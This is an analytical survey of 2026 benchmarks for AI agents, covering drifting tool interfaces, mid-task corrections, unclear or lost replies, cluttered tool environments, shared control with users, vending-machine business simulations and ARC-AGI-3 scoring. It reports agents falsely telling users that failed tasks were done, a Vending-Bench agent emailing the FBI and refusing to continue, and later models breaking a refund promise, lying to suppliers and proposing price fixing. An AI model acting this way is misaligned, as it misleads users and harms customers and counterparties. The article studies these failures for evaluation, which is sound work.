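The figures in their appendix are less clear. Across the three altered versions, records lowered success in 17 of 30 comparisons and raised it in the other 13. After the removals, where outdated information should do the most harm, records lowered success in seven of ten comparisons.

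According to the paper, there were no earlier records to give agents in the starting version of the shop, so scores there should have been the same in every condition. But DeepSeek scored 0.53 in the condition without records and 0.68 in the one with transcripts, and Qwen3 scored 0.59 in the condition without records and 0.41 in the one with summaries. Scores in the conditions with and without records differed by an average of 0.063 in the starting version, and by the same average after the removals. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of outdated records from chance.

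In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a much better controlled test. They built a simulated calendar, task list and mail client, each in pairs of versions that differ in one detail. For example, the field for participants is called "attendees" in one calendar and "guests" in the other. An agent first completes a task successfully on one version, then gets a similar task on the same version or the other one. A third group of agents gets only the final task. The final tasks are identical in all three groups, so only the agents' earlier experience differs.

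The changes don't trigger errors. If the agent writes "attendees" after the field has become "guests", the calendar accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting without participants. Real services can behave like this, and the same value can also mean different things in different places. Xu and colleagues found that the to-do app Todoist's own documentation and two MCP servers for it are inconsistent about whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest.

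When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Up-to-date experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49%. They reached 49% when the tool's definition, which was visible to them, listed the new field.

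The agents failed because experience stopped them from checking the documentation. Agents without experience searched it before writing in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed, and in every run when only the documentation listed the fields. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, did so in at most 6% of runs. The agents also didn't notice the damage. When the documentation was complete, they told the user that the task was done at the end of 347 of 348 failed runs.

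More experience made agents less successful after the tools changed, with success falling from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Storing the experience as notes or reusable scripts, instead of leaving it in the conversation, reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

The tasks are short, each with a single hidden change, and several of the six models are small and fast. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked the stored result after every write and nearly always corrected its mistake. So the effect isn't inevitable, and it may be weaker in stronger models.

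It probably also depends on whether the change produces visible errors. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names, had them learn by trial and error what each tool did, and then swapped some of the names between tasks. In this setup, an outdated call usually produces an error or an obviously wrong result. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks in 45% of sessions when the names stayed fixed and in none when they changed. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every session either way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 100% to 90%. Many of the weaker models kept testing their old assumptions or tried every tool again.

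### Getting agents to check

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that memory systems rarely track tool versions. But version labels alone may not help much. When Xu and colleagues added version numbers and a notice that the service had changed, success rose only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the instruction came with the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in the general instructions at the start. The instruction also had almost no effect when the documentation lacked the answer.

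Software can catch some outdated calls before they reach the tool. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes a program that repairs calls after changes such as renamed fields. The program raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 58.0% to 80.5% on one set of tests and from 71.7% to 81.3% on another. A program like this can detect that "attendees" is no longer a valid field, but it can't tell from a priority of 1 that the scale has been reversed, because 1 is valid whether it means the highest or the lowest priority.

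Agents can handle both kinds of change by reading back the stored result. When Xu and colleagues told agents to do this before reporting success, 91% succeeded with complete documentation and 69% without it. These agents made more than twice as many model calls as an agent with up-to-date experience.

Agents copy a habit of checking as readily as they copy an old tool call. This matters for test design because many studies of memory give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. When Xu and colleagues did this and included a step that checked the stored result, agents succeeded in 88% of tasks after a change, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves.

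## Experiments with corrections, faults and unclear replies during a task

An agent can also lose track of the facts even when its tools stay the same. Partway through a task, a customer may correct a date, a tool may return an error, or a booking system may accept a request without confirming it. The most direct way to measure how well an agent copes is to run the same task with and without such a disturbance.

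*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 open-weight models handle corrections and unclear replies during a task. It used 24 tasks, each from a different family, across eight areas including travel, finance, customer service and software. The verifier determines success from the result itself, such as which tickets a traveller holds. Separate checks cover whether the agent broke a rule along the way and whether its report was accurate.

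### One trip under three conditions

In one task, a traveller needs an outbound train and a hotel for a conference. She already has a return ticket, but a timetable change has left only four minutes for its connection, and the travel rules require at least twelve. The agent has to book the outbound train and the hotel, move the return journey to a workable train, keep new spending under 290 and send her the itinerary. Several combinations of trains and hotels would pass, but the cheapest outbound journey would fail because its connection is only eight minutes.

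In the ordinary condition, the agent has the correct dates from the beginning. In the correction condition, the task initially gives a conference start date that is one day too late. When the agent makes its first search or booking, the tool's result includes a notice with the correct date, and the task description shows that date from then on. The final requirements are the same in both conditions, and an agent that keeps using the old date always fails.

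In the third condition, the agent's first outbound booking returns the status "submitted", with a message that the result is not yet confirmed. Each model attempts this version twice, once where the booking succeeds and once where it fails, and gets the same reply both times. The agent can find out what happened by listing the traveller's bookings.

| What the agent does next | Booking went through | Booking did not go through |
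|---|---|---|
| Finishes without checking | pass | fail, no outbound ticket |
| Books again without checking | fail, two outbound tickets | pass |
| Lists the bookings, then decides | pass | pass |

Running both versions matters because an agent with a fixed habit can pass one of them by luck. Zhu and colleagues used unclear replies only in the twelve tasks that require an action of this kind. Each of the 15 models made 24 ordinary runs, 24 with a correction and 24 with an unclear reply, for a total of 1,080 runs.

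The agent's own tool calls trigger the corrections and unclear replies, so fast and slow models receive them at the same point in their work.

### The effect of corrections

The models completed 129 of 360 ordinary runs and 97 of 360 runs with a correction. Two models, Gemma 4 31B and a 27-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen3.6, completed 22 of the 24 ordinary tasks, while three models completed none. In 52 cases, a model completed the ordinary run of a task but failed the run with a correction, and in 20 cases the reverse happened.

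Some of those changes are surely due to chance, because no model attempted the same task twice under the same condition. One operator accidentally repeated eleven runs while moving work between rented machines, which gives a little evidence of how unstable single runs can be. The three runs repeated on the same machine were identical to the originals, but all eight repeated on a machine with a different graphics driver diverged. In five of those eight, either the score changed or the agent received the correction in only one of the two runs.

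If corrections had no effect, though, chance should produce about as many losses as gains. The split of 52 losses to 20 gains is therefore decent evidence that corrections made the tasks harder, but it would be stronger if the changes were spread evenly across tasks. Three tasks account for 19 of the losses and none of the gains. Without them the split is 33 to 20, which chance could explain much more easily. Zhu and colleagues don't calculate a significance level because the models all attempted the same tasks, so the pairs aren't independent.

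In the task with the most losses, the agent must buy office chairs from the cheapest acceptable supplier. The correction raises the quantity from 36 to 44, which moves a different supplier into a cheaper price band. The agent receives the correction when it first looks up a quote, so it has bought nothing yet and only needs to compare the prices again. In seven runs, agents still ordered 36 chairs.

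Most of the corrections work like this one. They test whether an agent takes up a change that is announced before the agent has any work to undo. A small trap is that the call that triggers the notice usually still returns the old information, so the agent has to read the source again to get the new version.

In the three software tasks, the correction arrives later, after the agent has successfully edited a file. On these tasks, seven pairs went from failure to success and only one went from success to failure, even though revising work already begun sounds harder than comparing prices again. Perhaps the correction prompted agents to reread a specification they had read too quickly the first time, but with one run per condition, the result could equally be luck.

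### Unclear replies about an action

The results for unclear replies are much more lopsided. On the twelve tasks that require such an action, the models completed 70 of 180 ordinary runs. When the reply was unclear, they completed 67 of 180 if the action had worked and 14 of 180 if it had failed. Even the two strongest models, which each completed eleven of the twelve tasks in ordinary runs, completed only two when the action had failed.

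The 67 successes don't show that agents handled the unclear reply well, because if the booking has gone through, an agent that ignores the message and carries on will still end up with the right tickets. A benchmark with only this version would have revealed almost no problem.

Zhu and colleagues then looked at what agents did after the reply. The agent got far enough to receive one in 310 of the 360 runs. It successfully checked the affected booking, refund or order first in 63 of these runs, and successfully retried the action first in 12. It did neither in the remaining 235, but still submitted its work as finished in 214 of them. Of those 235 runs, 52 of the 119 where the action had worked succeeded, as did none of the 116 where it had failed.

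When the action had failed, the 14 successes must have come from the 37 runs in which the agent checked or retried, because in the other runs the agent either never attempted the necessary action or left it undone. Those 37 runs had a success rate of 38%, about the same as in the ordinary condition (39%). Agents that followed up may have been better models or had easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that checking would have made the other runs succeed. But it suggests that agents had little extra difficulty with the rest of the task after following up.

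These agents rarely repeated an action without checking whether it had already worked. They broke a rule in 17 of the 157 runs where the action had worked but the reply was unclear, and that count includes violations other than duplicates. So they mostly failed by leaving something undone.

After seeing the scores, Zhu and colleagues split the results by hidden outcome and counted the follow-ups. This calls for less caution than usual because the gap is very large and is expected from the design, since an agent that never follows up can't succeed when the action has failed.

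In these tasks, a single call would show the agent whether the traveller has a ticket. If the agent had no way to check, it would be fair to argue that "submitted" isn't an error and that a sensible assistant might just tell her that her booking is awaiting confirmation.

### Would frontier models check?

None of the 15 models is a closed frontier model. The largest has 35 billion parameters, and the researchers ran all of them in compressed form on single machines with consumer hardware. Some scores also reflect the software around the model. Nemotron 3 Nano, which completed nothing, usually ended its runs by writing a tool call in a format that the server couldn't read. Leaving this model out barely changes the totals.

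Within this group, better models didn't consistently check more. In a cruder count based only on the tool's name, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 checked after an unclear reply in 3 of 24 runs, while the much weaker 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did so in 9 of 23. It would be hard to guess from these results alone what a frontier model would do.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested stronger models on a closely related problem. Its sandbox, Limbo, simulates six services, such as billing, email and software deployment, and interferes with chosen write actions in twelve ways. For example, an agent may see a request time out even though the service carried it out and only the reply was lost. The study included 25,930 runs across nine models. After a lost reply, frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. Li attributes the difference to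 frontier models checking before they retry.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that frontier models would do equally well on AGIBenchmark. An agent that never retries never creates a duplicate, so a low duplicate rate doesn't show how well an agent handles tasks where the first attempt failed. A timeout is also a clearer warning than the word "submitted". Limbo's instructions also include a request that every action happen exactly once. When Li removed it, weaker and faster models created noticeably more duplicates, while the strongest were unaffected. Frontier models would probably check more often than the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, but finding out how often would require running them on the same tasks.

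### When a check finds nothing

Checking whether a request succeeded works only if its outcome is already visible. In another of Limbo's faults, the request times out but still takes effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it. An agent that checks too soon finds nothing, concludes that the request failed and sends it again. Frontier models created duplicates in 56% of these runs. They also did so in 74% of runs where the network delivered a single request twice, which the agent can't detect beforehand.

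Li proves that no amount of checking solves the delayed case in general. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes when a request has been lost. It can do this only by sending the request again within those ten minutes. Now suppose the first request wasn't lost and takes effect an hour later. For the first ten minutes, everything the agent can observe is the same as before, so it sends the request again and both eventually go through. More generally, an agent that always finishes within time $T$ after a lost request will create a duplicate whenever the delay $\delta$ is long enough:

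$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the time a completed action takes to show up when the agent looks for it.

An agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and is willing to wait that long, but none of Limbo's tools specifies a maximum. In one version of the fault, the delay ranges from 40 seconds to two hours, and even waiting an hour worked less well than changing the tools.

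An idempotency key is a label that an agent attaches to a request. If a service receives two requests with the same key, it carries out only one, so the agent can safely repeat a request without knowing whether the first succeeded. When Li made every write action accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second.

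Evaluators can therefore treat a duplicate as evidence of poor judgement in the lost-reply case, because a better agent would have checked. In the delayed case it isn't necessarily evidence of that, because an agent without a key can only wait, ask a person or risk a duplicate. The agent is still responsible for what it tells the user, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, it reported that it had completed the task.

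Keys prevent duplicates but don't show whether an action took effect. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) demonstrates this in the software around the model. The experiment replayed recorded model outputs through several versions of a program that carries out tool calls, and crashed the program at chosen moments. With all its safeguards, the program repeated none of 200 actions after a crash or a repeated request, compared with 117 of 200 for each simpler version. Xu then removed the step in which the program checks the external system for the action's outcome. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the program couldn't establish whether the action had worked. The version with all the safeguards handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

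### ComplexMCP and its scores

Real tasks often combine several of these difficulties. Li, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba and two Chinese research institutions built *ComplexMCP* (2026) to test this, with 47 tasks and more than 300 tools. Seven of its simulated apps, including ones for messages, shopping, flights, shares and news, keep a lasting state. A random seed determines their starting contents and which calls fail during a run, for instance because of a network error.

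Many of the tools depend on one another. To send a message, an agent may first have to speed up the network, look up the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and ask for extra permissions. The instructions never name the tools, and the longest reference solution has more than 60 tool calls.

The verifier compares the agent's final state with a reference, item by item. For each item, let $s$ be its value at the start, $g$ its value in the reference and $a$ its value after the agent's run. The verifier counts

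$$T = \#\{s \neq g\}, \qquad M = \#\{s \neq g,\ a = g\}, \qquad M_b = \#\{s = g,\ a \neq g\}.$$

$T$ is the number of items that should change, $M$ is how many of them the agent changed correctly, and $M_b$ is the number of items that it changed but should have left alone. The completion rate and the misbehaviour rate are

$$R_c = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad R_b = \frac{M_b}{T}.$$

A run passes only if $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0$.

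In one published run, the user asks Gemini 3 Flash to cancel his pending share orders, sell everything he owns and bet against 50 Apple shares. It should then send him a link to a news story about the local toy industry and book him the cheapest economy flight from Zurich to Warsaw in two days' time. The agent sells the shares, finds the story and picks the right flight. But it books the seat for Carl Lee, the only passenger already saved in the app, when the user is Bobby Shaw. Out of 74 items that should have changed, 69 are correct, and the agent has wrongly changed one other:

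$$R_c = \frac{69}{74} \approx 93\%, \qquad R_b = \frac{1}{74} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The run fails, which seems right, since Bobby has no ticket. The example also shows that a completion rate is a poor measure of how important the missing part is. The rate counts stored items, and selling a few shares may change more of them than booking a flight does.

The misbehaviour rate also needs careful interpretation, because its denominator is the number of items that should have changed. One stray change gives a rate of 100% in a task with a single required change, but 1.4% in Bobby's task. An agent that does nothing has a perfect rate of zero, so GPT-5.1's rate of 1.4% is less impressive than it looks, given that its completion rate was only 24.6%.

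Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, at 55.3% (26 of the 47 tasks). Its average completion rate was 85.8%, as it often did most of a task but missed something. Three volunteers with experience of AI agents, using the same tools through typed commands, averaged 93.6%. The tasks were evidently possible, although people less familiar with such tools might have done worse.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the best agents would probably score well above Gemini 3 Flash's 55.3% now. Small gaps between the models also mean little, because with only 47 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about seven points. Gemini 3 Flash got the same score in all three of its trials, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro (44.7%) is only five tasks.

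### Three ways to fail in a cluttered environment

Li and colleagues found three recurring problems in the trajectories, one of which is that some models do worse when they have too many tools. They gave four models varying numbers of irrelevant tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did clearly worse with the full set, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 mostly maintained their performance, so newer models may no longer have this problem.

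The descriptions of all the tools take up about 30,000 tokens, which the model has to process again at every step. Showing an agent only the tools that seem relevant shortens this input, but it made agents perform much worse in this environment.

| Tools shown to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Those the agent searches for as it works | 36.9% | 25.5% |
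| The 60 closest to the user's request | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| The 30 closest to the user's request | 13.5% | 11.3% |

The likely reason is that a search by meaning misses tools the task needs but the request doesn't suggest. For example, nothing in "sell my shares" points to the tool that asks the user for his trading password. An agent that can search repeatedly does better because it can look for that tool after the sale fails.

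The second problem is that agents assume a clean starting state. Li and colleagues describe it as the most pervasive of the three. In their example, a shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds what the user wants and pays without checking the cart, so the user also buys the banana.

The same thing almost certainly happened in Bobby's task, though the paper attributes that failure only to the wrong passenger. The app already held an unpaid $940 booking for Carl Lee on a later flight to Warsaw, which the reference solution removes before paying. Gemini 3 Flash never looked at the existing bookings before calling a tool that pays for all of them, so it probably bought Carl two tickets. In its final message, it told Bobby that it had completed all his requests.

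This failure resembles the ones after unclear replies in AGIBenchmark, since a single read action would have prevented both. There, the system's reply indicated that something was unsettled, but here the agent gets no warning and has to think of checking by itself. Varying the cart's starting contents exposes the agent's habit of assuming the cart is empty, because that assumption causes no errors when the cart always starts empty.

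The third problem is giving up after an error that the agent could have overcome. In one run, GPT-5.1 had to like the latest post by a contact named Jeremy Guzman. It found the post, but the call to like it returned a network error with advice to try again. GPT-5.1 told the user about the error and stopped. The reference solution uses another tool to speed up the network and then likes the post.

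Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism" and found it most often in GPT-5.1. The model's tool use fits that description, with an average of 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and 10.1 for the volunteers. Its successor, GPT-5.2, behaved similarly in the simulated computer shop, where it suggested asking a colleague when a search returned too few results. "Defeatism" is a bit harsh for the Guzman run, though, because GPT-5.1 accurately reported that it hadn't done the task, so the user was much better informed than Bobby was.

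A network error is worth a second try, unlike the permanent removal of a tool. ComplexMCP's error message included advice to retry, so a vague message can't explain the failure.

### How much do faults cost?

ComplexMCP shows that agents mishandle some faults, but not how much the faults lower their scores, because Li and colleagues don't report results on the same tasks with the faults switched off. The benchmark could be used to make that comparison, since the seed controls which calls fail. Gaia2's noise category also allows a comparison with and without faults, although it changes several things at once.

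Other researchers have made such comparisons on simpler tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents using chaos engineering, the practice of testing software by breaking parts of it on purpose. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores airline customer service agents with and without injected faults. The eight most robust agents listed kept between 97% and 100% of their accuracy when faults occurred. Rewording their instructions reduced accuracy more for some of them, by 16% in one case.

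These eight agents are the best on the list, so faults may well affect weaker agents more. Still, the results suggest that a plain fault need not reduce performance much. ComplexMCP's faults may be harder to handle because recovery can require a second tool that the error message doesn't mention. The difficulty may instead come from the other 300 tools. Running ComplexMCP without faults, and then with faults but fewer tools, would help separate the two explanations.

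### Sharing control with a user

A user can also disturb an agent's work by being the only one who can carry out part of it. The simulated customer in the original τ-bench could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer tools and adds tasks from a phone company's support line. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can change settings on the phone. To fix a mobile data problem, for example, the agent may have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode and then check whether it worked.

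The researchers built these tasks by combining small faults, such as airplane mode being on or roaming being off, and selected 114 of the 2,285 combinations. In one of the two main setups, the agent shared control with the simulated customer. In the other, there was no customer, and the agent had every tool, including those for the phone.

Sharing control with the customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, to 42%.

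Not all of the loss comes from coordination, because the two versions differ in more than who holds the tools. An agent working alone also gets a summary of the problem and a description of what counts as success. In the shared version, it has to learn these by talking to the customer. In a check of 50 conversations, the simulated customer also made errors in three that prevented the agent from completing the task.

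Another condition helps separate reasoning from coordination. The agent again worked with the customer, but Barres and colleagues gave it the full sequence of tool calls that would solve the problem, including the customer's. Both models did better than they had without the plan, and o4-mini gained more. So the models had trouble working out what to do as well as getting the customer to do it. Long tasks were hard with or without the customer. With the customer, both models solved almost none of the tasks that required more than seven actions, and the advantage of working alone shrank as tasks got longer.

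The best models now solve nearly all of these tasks with the customer present. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a leaderboard of 30 models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Sharing control with the customer can therefore lower either model's score by at most 1.1 percentage points, since a model working alone could score no higher than 100%. Measuring any remaining effect would require harder tasks.

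## Long business simulations and games with unstated rules

Much real work requires staying coherent over thousands of steps and working out how a new environment behaves. A shopkeeper has to act in October on what she agreed with a supplier in March, and someone who opens an unfamiliar program may have to press buttons to find out what they do. Short tasks with documented tools barely test these abilities. A phone-support call, for example, ends after a few dozen steps, and the agent starts with a description of every tool.

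### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests coherence with a business whose individual tasks are all easy. An agent runs one vending machine with twelve slots, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders drinks and snacks by email, sets prices and collects the takings. A sub-agent does the on-site jobs, such as moving goods from storage into the machine.

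The environment is dynamic during a run. Each tool call advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what customers bought and whether it has new email. Orders arrive a few days after the agent places them. A language model writes the suppliers' replies using facts about real wholesalers.

The program calculates a product's sales from its reference price, its normal number of daily sales and its elasticity, which sets how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 20% above the reference would cut sales by 30%. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the range of products, and adds random noise.

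A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at that point, which is the sum of its cash, any cash still in the machine, and the purchase price of unsold stock. Each model made five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Days until sales stopped |
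|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

The averages hide enormous variation. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two ended with $500 or less, so the three successful runs must have averaged at least

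$$\frac{5 \times 2{,}218 - 2 \times 500}{3} \approx \$3{,}363.$$

In its best runs, Sonnet tracked stock and average sales and noticed that customers bought more at weekends, a pattern the human player missed. But the human player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, and Sonnet could not be expected to avoid bankruptcy that reliably.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

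Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered goods, and the supplier confirmed an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although deliveries can come later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because the storage was empty.

Checking again later would have solved the problem. Instead, the agent looked for a support team that didn't exist. It also misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the business. By message 193, it was emailing an imaginary executive team about a critical failure, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

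The simulation has no way to close the business, so it kept charging the daily fee. The agent took the fee for theft and, at message 359, reported a cybercrime to the FBI. When an automatic reminder told it to continue its mission, it refused, saying "the business is dead". Its later replies included an invented crime database entry and a notice about the laws of physics. Its last reply, at message 1,076, was empty.

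Most of the other failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began with the same kind of mistake about a delivery. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then threatened the supplier with legal action for weeks. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini typed out the names of tools instead of calling them. The models rarely recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its attempt to restock, tried again, and made some sales.

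### Was a full context window to blame?

The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Backlund and Petersson concluded that long inputs alone can't explain the agents' failures. For nine models, they compared the average day when sales stopped with the average day when this window became full, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

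That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. For the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. A high correlation wouldn't prove that full windows cause collapses either, since an agent that does little each day takes more simulated days both to fill its window and to reach any given point in its run.

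A full context window could also hurt performance, either because the long input confuses the model or because the agent forgets things as the oldest messages drop out. A collapse weeks after the window fills is evidence against the first explanation but would be expected under the second.

In a more direct test, which varied the size of the context window, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, and its performance also declined over time with only 10,000. If forgetting were the main problem, the larger window should have helped. The test used one weak model with five runs per setting, so the result is only suggestive. The transcript of the FBI run is perhaps more convincing. That run lasted about 18 days and the trouble started before message 190, whereas Sonnet's window took 51 days to fill on average, so the agent had probably not lost any of its history when it misjudged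 the delivery.

### Two ways to earn $580

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash finished with almost the same average net worth. Gemini did well in one run and failed within days in the other four, without selling anything. GPT-4o mini increased its net worth in two runs and failed early in the other three, with few sales. On average, it sold five times as many goods as Gemini, and more than the human player, but gained little from them because it charged too little. The net-worth figures don't show a developer that both agents need help avoiding early failures and that GPT-4o mini also needs better pricing.

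Profit can rank failures in the wrong order. Sonnet's lowest score, $476 with no sales, almost certainly comes from the FBI run. It equals the starting $500 minus twelve daily fees, and the same numbers appear in the agent's crime report. The clock moves only when the agent acts, so an agent that gives up early apparently also stops paying fees. As a result, a run with one of the most complete breakdowns in the experiment scored well above GPT-4o's average of $335, even though GPT-4o sold 258 items per run.

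High profits are much more informative. An agent can't multiply its money over several months without ordering, stocking and pricing all reasonably well. But net worth also counts unsold goods in full, even though they may never sell. In Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage.

More detailed records can separate these cases. The number of units sold and the day of the last sale already distinguish an agent that underprices from one that gives up. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, lists similar additions in other business simulations. One simulation reports a profile of capabilities across parts of the business, and another traces gains and losses to particular actions. The second seems more useful for diagnosis, because an early mistake about a delivery can lower every later measure of stocking and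 sales.

### Higher profits and broken promises

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor to the original test. It lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. These additions draw on experience with real businesses, where agents also struggled. For example, a version of Claude ran an office shop for Anthropic at a loss. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts.

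Earlier in 2026, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gave final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In late July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same San Francisco street. Competition makes this figure hard to compare with the earlier ones. All four balances are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs, the company behind both benchmarks, estimated a good strategy could earn in the single-machine version.

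An agent that averages $11,000 at the end of a year can't often have given up in its third week. The documented failures of the 2026 models mostly concern conduct. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the competition and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements and lied to suppliers. Keeping the agreements would hardly have been better, since price fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries.

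A bank balance doesn't show whether an agent earned its money acceptably. An agent that never pays a refund it owes keeps a higher balance, and so gets a better score, just as it would from honest income. An evaluator has to check separately for unpaid refunds and false statements.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, has 135 small puzzle games. The agent's instructions amount to "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, whereas a vending agent is at least told that its job is to make money.

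At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes while the agent thinks, so the environment would be static by Gaia2's definition. The game is difficult because the agent has to discover the effect of every key by trying it. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics.

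Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and an agent may pass it by luck. Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones. For example, a player might learn on one level that a key rotates an object and on another that the object must match a target, then need to use both facts together. An agent that passed the first level without understanding the rotation will struggle on later ones.

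The foundation describes four components of the ability being tested: exploring, building a model of how the game works, inferring a goal, and planning, but the score doesn't separate them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based discovery games, partly separates them by comparing an agent's progress with and without the rules. If an agent fails even when given the rules, finding them can't be its only problem.

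### Scoring by actions

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the median person among those who completed it. Let $h$ be this baseline and $a$ the number of actions the agent took. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the level score is

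$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose an agent completes four of the six levels in a game.

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
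| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | not completed | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6.46 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 6.46/21, or 30.8%. A second cap limits the score to the weighted share of completed levels, here 10/21, or 47.6%, which this agent's score doesn't reach. The formula in the foundation's paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would give 31.6%. The benchmark score is the average score over all games.

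Because of the squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. The designers wanted to penalise agents that try everything until something works. However, the score doesn't penalise thinking time, so an agent can reason for an hour before pressing a key. Long reasoning is why GPT-5 scored zero on Gaia2's time scenarios.

As with profit, agents with different strengths can get similar scores. An agent that completed only the first three levels, at the human pace, would score 28.6%, close to the 30.8% of the agent above. It may have failed level 4 because it couldn't combine rules, whereas the agent above combined them but explored wastefully on level 3. The level scores show where the two agents differ, but they don't explain why.

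### What the agent remembers between moves

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. If each game had six levels, an agent that completed only the tutorial of every game at the human pace would score almost 5%, so these models were completing very little. Within eight months, the best models had nearly solved the benchmark.

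| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not listed |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not listed |
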